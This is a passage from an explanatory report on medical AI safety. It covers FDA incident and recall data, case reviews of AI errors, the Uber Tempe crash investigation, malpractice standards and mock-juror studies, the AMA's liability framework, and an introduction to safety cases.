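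The trial provides the best evidence on whether patients do better with the tool, because it compared randomised groups and followed almost everyone. But its safety panel reviewed only advice that came with a red alert, so it would not have reviewed a visit with a green tick. The trial's follow-up also ended months before the baby's birth. The interviews could not have established whether the prescription was wrong, but in one of them a nurse said that her team used AI Consult mostly in antenatal care, an aspect of exposure that the other studies did not measure.

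## Incident reports and accident investigations

Some dangers come to light only because somebody reports them, as happened with the unsafe prescription at Penda. Investigators then work backwards from the event to find out what treatment the patient received, who chose it, what the screen showed at the time and why the software produced that output. While a hazard analysis lists ways an injury could happen, investigators can find out how an actual injury happened if the records survive.

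### Reports to the US regulator

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medium-risk or high-risk medical device may have contributed to a death or injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and anyone else may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 incident reports from January 2015 to October 2021 about medical devices that use machine learning. Of these, 43 (16 per cent) described harm to a patient, 11 (4 per cent) described near misses in which somebody stopped the problem in time, and 175 described faults that could have caused harm in other circumstances.

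Most of these events had little to do with a model's predictions. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, many of them about mechanical faults such as an X-ray arm that moved without a command. Of the 43 reports of harm, 23 concerned extra exposure to X-rays, typically because a scan failed and staff had to repeat it. An algorithm's error, such as an inaccurate measurement of urine in the bladder, was the main problem in only 25 of the 266 reports.

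| Main problem | Reports | Reports of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| How someone used it | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Reports about use were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm as reports about device problems, but differences in reporting may exaggerate the danger of user mistakes. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that could injure someone even if nobody was hurt, whereas a harmless mistake with a working device will often go unreported. If users had made 57 harmless mistakes that nobody reported, counting them would lower the share of use problems involving harm to 10 of 75, the same 13 per cent as for device problems.

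It is also hard to separate device faults from user errors. Five people took a reading with a home heart monitor while having a heart attack, and it reported a normal rhythm. The monitor can detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and the rhythm may stay normal during a heart attack, so the readings could have been correct. One of the five delayed seeking emergency care because of the result. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error and pointed to the product's labelling. But someone with chest pain could easily take "normal" to mean that their heart is fine, and the manufacturer could reduce that risk by printing a warning beside every normal result.

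In another case, a staff member was planning a patient's radiotherapy from home during the pandemic, on a laptop with a small screen, and accidentally clicked a function that moved the target area. The colleague who approved the plan did not notice, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. This counts as user error under the reporting categories, although a larger screen, a locked target or a more careful approval step could each have prevented it.

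### Reports without a count of uses

MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so its reports cannot show how risky a device is. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × chance of a problem per use × chance that somebody reports it

Suppose hospitals use one scanner two million times and it has a problem once in 10,000 uses. They use another scanner 20,000 times and it has a problem once in 1,000 uses. If staff report a fifth of all problems, the first scanner will have 40 reports and the second will have 4, even though the first scanner's problem rate is a tenth of the second's.

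Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be reported than others. Everyone in the room notices when an X-ray arm hits a patient. If software misses a small tumour, the patient may learn of the cancer two years later, and nobody may think to check the software's output. Omissions are therefore likely to be scarce in incident databases even if they are common in practice.

A rise in incident reports can be hard to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, examines TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before then, and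 has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and allege that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

Reports involving TruDi rose from about 3 a year to about 25. If surgeons also used it in eight or nine times as many operations, the risk per operation might not have changed. Publicity could have encouraged people to report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. An increase this large still justifies an investigation.

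Even if the risk did rise, the reports do not establish that machine learning caused the increase. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Acclarent said the AI identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points. A wrong position on the screen might come from that software, the sensors that track the instruments, or a poor match between the scan and the patient's head. An investigator would need the scan, the tracking data and the software version to tell these apart.

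The same difficulty affects the database as a whole. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may involve model errors that the person reporting did not recognise. A problem blamed on an algorithm may also have another cause. At least 16 reports were complaints that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, and that some of the other reports arose from how data were displayed. It did not fully explain each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

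### Recalls and software updates

A recall, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, is better evidence of a fault than an unconfirmed report. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8 per cent), half within 458 days of authorisation.

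| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about one | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The evidence that clinical testing prevents recalls is weak. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with one, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The difference was much clearer for hardware. Devices that included it had 4.45 times the recall rate of devices without it (1.92 to 10.66). Devices with hardware have more parts that can fail, such as batteries, cables and moving arms.

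The data do not quite support Ren and colleagues' further conclusion that problems with use triggered recalls most often. They searched MAUDE and European safety notices for any reported problem with each recalled device, whether or not it led to the recall. They found problems with use for 12 of the 43 devices, software problems for 11, and wrong or unexpected output for 10. For 22 devices, they found no report or notice in either source.

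Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at the stated reasons for recalls and got a different result. Of 113 recalls affecting 40 devices, 85 (75 per cent) were for software issues, but few of their examples concern a model's predictions. One product could bring up another patient's scan, another recorded the same blood glucose reading twice, and two were slow to start. The example most likely to be a model failure is a product whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment. A single device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls, so the percentages depend heavily on a few products.

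*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 devices to 182 recalls. According to Tuoi Tre News, 43 per cent of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that testing before launch missed problems that ordinary use exposed.

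Software updates make it harder to trace an event to its cause. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite 2026 research by Li, Guo and others in which 44.9 per cent of AI radiology devices had received new software versions. The records often do not connect those versions to later adverse events. Suppose a manufacturer updates a tool in May, but a hospital does not install the update until July. In June, the hospital reports that the tool missed a lung tumour, but does not record which version it was using. An engineer who tests the new version on the same scan may find no fault and close the case, while other hospitals continue to use the old version.

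### A reporting scheme for AI errors

ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, has expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI. The network has collected confidential reports of problems with medical technology since 1972. Clinicians and hospitals can now report wrong outputs or unsafe behaviour by any AI tool used in patient care, including errors that someone caught in time. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

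This could fill a gap in the FDA's database, which covers medical devices. Many AI scribes and general chatbots are not regulated as devices, yet respondents to an ECRI survey encountered scribes more often than any other tool. The 124 respondents were mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31 per cent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

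These figures are not error rates, because one respondent may work at a clinic with a single AI tool and another at a hospital group with fifty. The large "unsure" group points to a weakness in any voluntary scheme. If a third of the people responsible for safety do not know whether they have seen an AI error, many errors will never reach ECRI.

### Reviewing one case in detail

Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss a death or complication to learn from it. Mui and colleagues adapt these conferences to AI. Reviewers reconstruct an event without assigning personal blame and classify it in four parts. Mui and colleagues' methotrexate case concerns a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who has just joined a new practice.

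| Part | What it describes | In the methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed a weakness | The records from her previous clinic give no dosing frequency, and her pill bottle is labelled "daily" |
| Mechanism | How the AI, or the work around it, created a risk | The model defers to the bottle and does not recognise that daily methotrexate is dangerous |
| Clinical pathway | How this affects care | The model recommends a daily refill, which could poison her if the doctor accepts it |
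| Corrective action | What the institution changes | The clinic adds an automatic frequency check, verification of her medication history and a pharmacist's review |

Separating the trigger from the mechanism helps keep reviewers from stopping at the first fault they find. A clinic that noticed only the incomplete records might improve how it transfers them, but the model could still repeat any other mistake on a pill bottle. If the developer noticed only the model's error, it might retrain the model while the clinic continued to receive incomplete records.

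Reviewers can make these distinctions only if someone preserves the evidence. Mui and colleagues want clinicians to record the basic facts and investigators to add technical details later. The right-hand column gives examples of what each item could reveal in this case.

| Evidence | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Input | Whether the records gave a wrong frequency or none at all |
| Output | Whether the model expressed any doubt about the dose |
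| Model version and settings | What instructions the model had, and whether an update has since changed its behaviour |
| Interface | Whether the doctor saw the source of the word "daily" or only a button to approve the refill |
| Logs | Whether the doctor opened the old records, and how long they spent before signing |

Mui and colleagues had instructed the model, Claude Opus 4.7, to name any missing information and explain how it would change the recommendation. The input stated that the records gave no frequency, but the model still recommended 10 mg a day and routine follow-up. Incomplete records were therefore only part of the problem, since the model had enough information to question the dose. A reviewer who had the output but not the instructions could have blamed the clinic for not asking the model to check for missing information.

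This evidence is sometimes unavailable, for instance because a supplier controls the logs. Mui and colleagues would still hold the review and record the gap as a weakness for the institution to fix. Each review should end with a named person responsible for the correction and a plan for following it up. In the United States, a hospital that conducts reviews within a qualifying safety programme may get legal protection for the material. This protection encourages staff to speak openly, but legal responsibility for the event is a separate matter.

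Mui and colleagues have so far tried the method only on five illustrative cases, which two of them classified. Each case had a complete input and output and no conflicting accounts from witnesses. In a real review, a doctor and a pharmacist may remember the screen differently. A review also can't start until clinicians recognise that AI was involved, so the method will tend to miss errors that look like ordinary human mistakes.

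A case review also provides no rate, but a hospital can calculate one more easily than the FDA can. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want incident reports to include the number of uses where possible. If a clinic's software has drafted 6,000 refills and staff have found three with a dangerous dosing frequency, the known rate is 1 in 2,000. The true rate may be higher, but the clinic can compare the known rate with the one in its hazard analysis and revise its safety argument if necessary.

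### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019. The car had recorded what its software detected and planned, and a camera had filmed the employee, so investigators could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in detail.

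| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer around it and begins a one-second delay |
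| 0.2 | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) and was roughly 110 metres away when the system first registered her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 20² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 metres. The system did not brake in time because it failed to predict where she was going.

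Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along a lane, although she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as she was.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because the system produced false alarms, and it did not want the car to brake hard for obstacles that weren't there. During the delay, the system checked the danger and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to intervene if necessary, but the system did not warn the operator until the delay was over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided Herzberg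 in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The operator had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. It could review video of its operators but rarely did, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's drug impairment, her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the testing.

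| Link in the chain | Where it belongs | What Uber changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable classification and discarded positions | Technical | The system keeps an object's history when its classification changes |
| No provision for crossing away from a crosswalk | Technical, based on a false assumption about the setting | The system considers that a pedestrian may cross anywhere |
| One-second delay before braking | Technical, but dependent on an alert operator | Uber removed the delay |
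| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Technical | The braking stays on during tests |
| Operator looking at a phone | Setting | Two people ride in each car, and Uber monitors their attention |
| Weak safety management | Setting | Uber introduced a formal safety management system |

The one-second delay in automatic braking shows most clearly how the two kinds of risk combined, because an alert operator might have made the delay harmless, and faster braking might have made the operator's distraction matter less. Uber's engineers relied on the operator as a safeguard, while its managers removed the second employee and did little to check that the remaining one was watching. A hospital makes the same mistake if it relies on doctors to check a tool's output but gives them too little time to do it.

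The NTSB's investigation was far more detailed than most reviews of medical AI can be, because few clinics record both the software's internal decisions and what the user was looking at. But it covers only one crash, so it cannot show how often this combination of failures occurs.

### Patterns across 1,331 incidents involving children

Researchers can also look for patterns by classifying many public accounts of harm. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Most came from the OECD's incident monitor, and the rest from two other public databases. The researchers assigned each incident one main failure mode, a term they use more broadly than engineers who apply it to a model's output.

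| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, including poor oversight and unsuitable settings | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Some of these harms involved no malfunction. In Almendralejo, Spain, school students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The app worked as its users intended, and the girls it harmed had never used it. A 14-year-old died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues attribute the incident mainly to overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, and point out that such a relationship can do harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. A test that examines one message at a time could therefore miss the danger.

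Jiao and colleagues caution that their "pathways" from failure to harm show association, not cause. A pathway means only that coders recorded both the failure and the harm in the same incident. The counts also reflect what becomes public, and journalists are more likely to report an arrest or a lawsuit than a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot. Coders' agreement on the main failure was 0.67, below the conventional threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions, so the researchers treat these findings as provisional.

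Assigning each incident only one main failure also hides how failures combine. At a high school in the Baltimore area, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues count this as a failure of the model's reliability, although they attribute its severity to how the alarm was escalated. When several failures contributed to an incident, they chose the one closest to the harm. This rule may bias the totals towards deployment failures and misuse, which tend to occur later than faults in the model. Under it, the Tempe crash might count only as a failure of human oversight, and the totals would omit the unstable classification, the missing provision for pedestrians and the one-second delay.

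## The standard of care: what counts as an error and who answers for it

Somebody has to decide what a tool's output should have been before researchers can count its errors or a court can decide who should pay for one. A pedestrian is either in a car's path or not, but medicine has several ways of choosing the right answer, and they sometimes give different results.

### Three yardsticks for one patient

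Researchers usually test a model by comparing its output with a label, the answer they have recorded as correct for each case. They could also compare it with a written guideline, which sets out what to do for most people with a condition, or with what a competent clinician would do for this particular patient.

Suppose an 86-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. A doctor put her on aspirin fifteen years ago, when that was common. She now has advanced cancer and a few weeks to live. An AI tool reads her record and recommends replacing the aspirin with an anticoagulant, a more effective drug for preventing these strokes.

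| Yardstick | Right answer | Reason | Is the tool right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Aspirin | The researchers used her existing prescription as the label | No |
| Guideline | An anticoagulant | It prevents strokes in most people of her age with this condition | Yes |
| Competent clinician | Neither drug | Both can cause bleeding, and she is unlikely to live long enough to benefit | No |

Stopping the aspirin and giving nothing else would suit her best, but a tool that recommended this would be wrong according to both the label and the guideline.

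A medical AI system's answer can be checked against a label, a guideline or a clinician's judgment. Labels let a computer mark thousands of answers, but they are only as reliable as their source, as Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis showed. Anyone can read a guideline, but it goes out of date and cannot cover every patient. A clinician can consider the patient's wishes and which drugs the local pharmacy stocks, but clinicians differ, and the doctors who graded Penda's notes often disagreed about whether a visit contained any error. Courts mostly judge care by what a competent clinician would do, and treat guidelines as evidence of that.

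### Negligence in the United States and England

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. In the United States, a jury often decides whether there was a breach, after hearing from experts hired by each side.

US jurors have traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with custom, the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) report in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that some jurisdictions have moved to a "reasonable physician" standard. The difference matters when a profession is slow to change. If few hospitals use a cheap tool that reliably finds bleeding in the brain, a doctor who works without it is following custom, but a jury could still decide that a reasonable physician would have used it.

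England's basic test for medical negligence comes from a judge's directions to a jury in 1957, although a judge normally decides such cases without a jury. John Bolam had sued, unsuccessfully, after suffering fractures during electroconvulsive therapy that his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether relaxants were worth the risk. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field would accept the practice as proper, even if others would not.

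In 1997 the House of Lords, then the highest court, added a condition in the case of Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him. The Lords held that a judge can reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, although they expected this to be rare. An English doctor who ignored a correct AI warning would therefore need both colleagues who would have ignored it too and a defensible reason, such as the tool's record of false alarms.

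Under the Bolam test, two doctors can treat the same patient differently without either being negligent. One might stop a dying woman's aspirin at once, and another might continue it for a week while she considers the choice. If a test set has only one correct label for each case, one of these decisions would count as an error.

### Right or wrong advice, followed or rejected

In the table below, advice is right if it would have led to the best result for the patient, which may become clear only afterwards.

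| Advice and response | Likely effect on the patient | Clinician's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | The patient gets suitable treatment | Little risk, because there is usually no injury to sue over |
| Right, rejected | The patient may miss a treatment they needed | At risk if competent doctors would have given that treatment, but usually protected if the alternative was standard care |
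| Wrong, followed | The patient may get harmful treatment | At risk if competent doctors would not have given it, but usually protected if it was standard care |
| Wrong, rejected | The error does not reach the patient | Little risk, unless the clinician substitutes another mistake |

Courts judge a decision on what the doctor could have known when making it, so two cases in the third row can have different outcomes. A doctor who approves daily methotrexate for arthritis has little defence, since competent doctors know that the drug is taken weekly. A doctor who follows advice to give a standard dose of chemotherapy, and whose patient then has an unpredictable reaction, has probably not been negligent.

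The risk of a lawsuit therefore comes mainly from the second and third rows. Physicians in the CORA experiment often made both kinds of error.

On this analysis, the legally safest course for a doctor is to give standard care whatever the AI recommends. W. Nicholson Price II and colleagues warned in 2019 that the law's preference for standard care could discourage doctors from accepting personalised advice, even when it would help the patient. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that they also encouraged doctors to learn when a tool applies and how much confidence it deserves.

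### Experiments with mock jurors

Tobia and colleagues tested how ordinary people judge doctors who accept or reject an AI system's advice. In March 2020, they had about 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of a story about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a dose five times as high, and the doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

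*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults in 2023, and with 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher rating means less blame.

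| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The journal printed the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

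US participants judged doctors most harshly for rejecting an AI's advice to give standard care. In 2020, participants rated doctors who gave standard care against the AI's advice slightly lower than doctors who followed its advice to give a fivefold dose. In 2023, the two ratings were about the same. This contradicts the prediction that standard care is always the safest choice.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting the high dose as statistically equivalent in all three groups, but they allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.7 to 0.8 points. That margin is as large as the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice among US adults in 2023, which they treat as meaningful. The US result is still fairly secure, since the data are compatible with an advantage of at most 0.36 points for accepting the high dose. For German physicians,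 the advantage could be as large as 0.67 points.

Both studies excluded many participants. In 2020, 693 people failed comprehension checks, and the groups left for analysis ranged from 284 to 401 people, although the results held when Tobia and colleagues included everyone. In the later study, only 1,202 of 2,291 US participants remained. Nobody heard expert witnesses or discussed the case with other jurors, and a rating of 4.74 does not show what verdict a jury would reach. The patient was always harmed, so the experiments cover only the second and third rows of the liability table. Every version included AI, so they cannot show whether having the tool made the doctor's position better or worse.

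Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a different experiment, from March 2026, which asked 282 participants, as jurors, for something closer to a verdict. In the case they considered, a radiologist finds no bleeding on a brain scan that AI has correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleeding and causes irreversible injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

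Nearly 75 per cent of participants found that the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. That fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. If the two groups were the same size, the margin of error on this 22-point difference is about 11 points either way. The patient's injury was the same in both versions. Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for an independent look, even though it led to the same mistake.

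The same researchers had earlier used this case in a larger experiment, with 1,334 participants according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the bleeding, and they judged the radiologist less harshly when told about the AI's error rate. The error rate should matter to a jury. A juror who hears that "the computer caught it" may think the bleeding was obvious, but ignoring an alert would look much more understandable if most of the computer's alerts were false, as with Epic's first sepsis model.

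Some jurors also want to blame the AI itself, which the law does not allow. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment with 199 US participants and two scenarios about generative AI. A third of the participants assigned some fault to the system. When told that it was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often reassigned that fault to the victim and the person using the AI. The scenarios were not specifically medical, but if jurors behave the same way in a malpractice trial, doctors could take on blame that jurors first assigned to the software. Patients could lose too, because in many US states a plaintiff who bears more than half the fault gets nothing.

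Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict influences the settlement.

### The American Medical Association's framework

Malpractice law concentrates on the doctor, but liability also affects the hospitals that choose AI tools and the companies that build them, as *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, published a framework for dividing responsibility among the three. It builds on the association's earlier guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

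The framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the main argument that doctors should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when they do not control much of the tool's development and deployment. For example, a doctor can notice a daily dose of methotrexate, but cannot inspect the training data or decide how many refills the clinic schedules per hour.

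*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which oblige one party to a contract to cover the other's losses. These clauses can undo a division of responsibility that a court, or the AMA, considers fair. For example, if a court holds a developer 60 per cent responsible for a $1 million injury and a hospital 40 per cent, but the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital may have to pay the full million.

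In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to answer for harmful errors.

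The AMA has an interest in protecting its members, but its argument about control is reasonable, especially where use is compulsory. The difficulty is the phrase "as intended". If a product's instructions require a doctor to review every output, the developer could argue that a doctor who missed an error did not review it properly. Doctors might then lose protection when they need it most. Broader protection, however, would weaken their incentive to check the outputs.

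Developers take different positions. Michael Abramoff, founder of Digital Diagnostics, says that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its output and that his company, which makes autonomous software for detecting diabetic eye disease, already does. Accepting liability is easier for the maker of a product that performs one narrow task without a doctor than for the maker of a chatbot that comments on any illness. AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance because outsiders find it hard to identify flaws in an opaque system.

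Contracts can already protect developers. In a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a term relies on doctors to catch the tool's errors, though clinicians who were given wrong advice in the experiments often failed to correct it. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does.

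In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's adverse outcome, and 41 per cent favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

### How fear of a lawsuit changes the effect of an error

*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians about AI systems that explain their advice. All ten worried that doctors might rely on such a system without thinking critically, which could amount to negligence. One said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability". Another worried about how a written record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice might affect a later case. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these worries are, but they suggest that doctors can fear blame whether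 or not they follow the AI's advice.

The pressure to agree with AI may be stronger. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the study of one and two readings, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, so a lawyer could later find a warning that the radiologist dismissed. A radiologist who is nearly certain that an alert is false may still order another scan to avoid a small chance of a lawsuit, even though this causes the patient anxiety and discomfort.

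The formula for the accuracy of a clinician and model shows how this pressure could affect patients. In an invented example, fear makes a clinician accept more of the model's advice, both right and wrong.

| | Without fear | With fear |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 80% |
| Right advice rejected | 10% | 4% |
| Final accuracy if the tool is wrong 10% of the time | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| Final accuracy if the tool is wrong 30% of the time | 78.0% | 73.2% |

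Fear helps if the tool's error rate is below about 17 per cent and does damage if it is higher. Even with the better tool, the share of all cases in which the clinician fails to catch wrong advice rises from 5 to 8 per cent. A hospital that relies on human review to stop rare but lethal errors could therefore become less safe while its overall accuracy improves.

Legal worries can also change the workflow. A hospital might require radiologists to read every scan before they see the AI's result, because jurors seem to respect that order. This preserves an independent opinion but takes time, and first readings will be rushed if the department doesn't allow for it. Doctors who worry that their notes could be used against them might write down less about why they overruled a tool, leaving investigators without evidence they need to trace the cause of an injury.

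### When a common tool changes the standard

If most radiologists come to use a tool that detects brain bleeds, working without it may no longer count as customary care. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the standard of care may evolve to include AI. A miss that was once an understandable human error could then become negligence because the software would have caught it. In England, a doctor who did not use the tool would still be protected as long as a responsible body of doctors also worked without it and could defend that choice logically.

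Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as its use spread, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what they think is common. The evidence so far does not support this. Among US adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, even though AI became much more familiar in those years. The two studies recruited participants through different survey companies, so the change may not reflect a real shift in opinion. The later data also predate much of the current use of language models in clinics.

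Widespread use could also hide a tool's mistakes. Suppose a popular tool recommends anticoagulants for dying patients and most doctors come to accept the advice. Researchers who take their labels from the resulting prescriptions will score the recommendation as correct, and an expert witness may truthfully describe it as normal practice. The first and third yardsticks would no longer show the error, even though what is best for the patient had not changed. To detect it, a hospital could ask specialists who have not seen the tool's advice to judge a sample of cases, and check how patients fared under each choice.

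## Assurance cases: linking each clinical hazard to a model test

A hospital about to start using an AI tool may have a hazard analysis, a table of test results and a policy that doctors check every output. Somebody still has to explain why these make the tool safe enough for that hospital. An assurance case is a structured argument for that conclusion. It states a claim, gives reasons for it and attaches evidence to each reason. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case.

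In the UK and several other countries, operators of nuclear plants, public transport and defence equipment must produce safety cases, according to *Changing the patient safety mindset* (Sujan and Habli, 2023). Manufacturers of health IT for the NHS in England have had to do so since 2013. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* explains that a safety case's argument typically has to show that an organisation has identified all the risks, controls them appropriately and monitors whether the controls work.

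Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to summarise patient records for ward doctors, and the model sometimes leaves out a penicillin allergy. The part of the safety case on this hazard might contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Patients with a recorded allergy will very rarely get penicillin because a summary omitted it |
| Context | Adult wards, one version of the summariser, and prescribing software that compares each order with the patient's allergy list |
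| Reason | The patient gets the drug only if the model omits the allergy and the prescribing software also fails to stop the order |
| Evidence about the model | A test on the records of patients with the allergy |
| Evidence about the prescribing software | Trial orders for invented patients |
| Evidence after launch | A monthly count of summaries that omit a recorded allergy |

Writing down the reason for a claim makes the claim easier to challenge. A reader can see that the claim no longer holds if somebody turns off the prescribing check, even if the model stays the same.

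### From a clinical requirement to a model test

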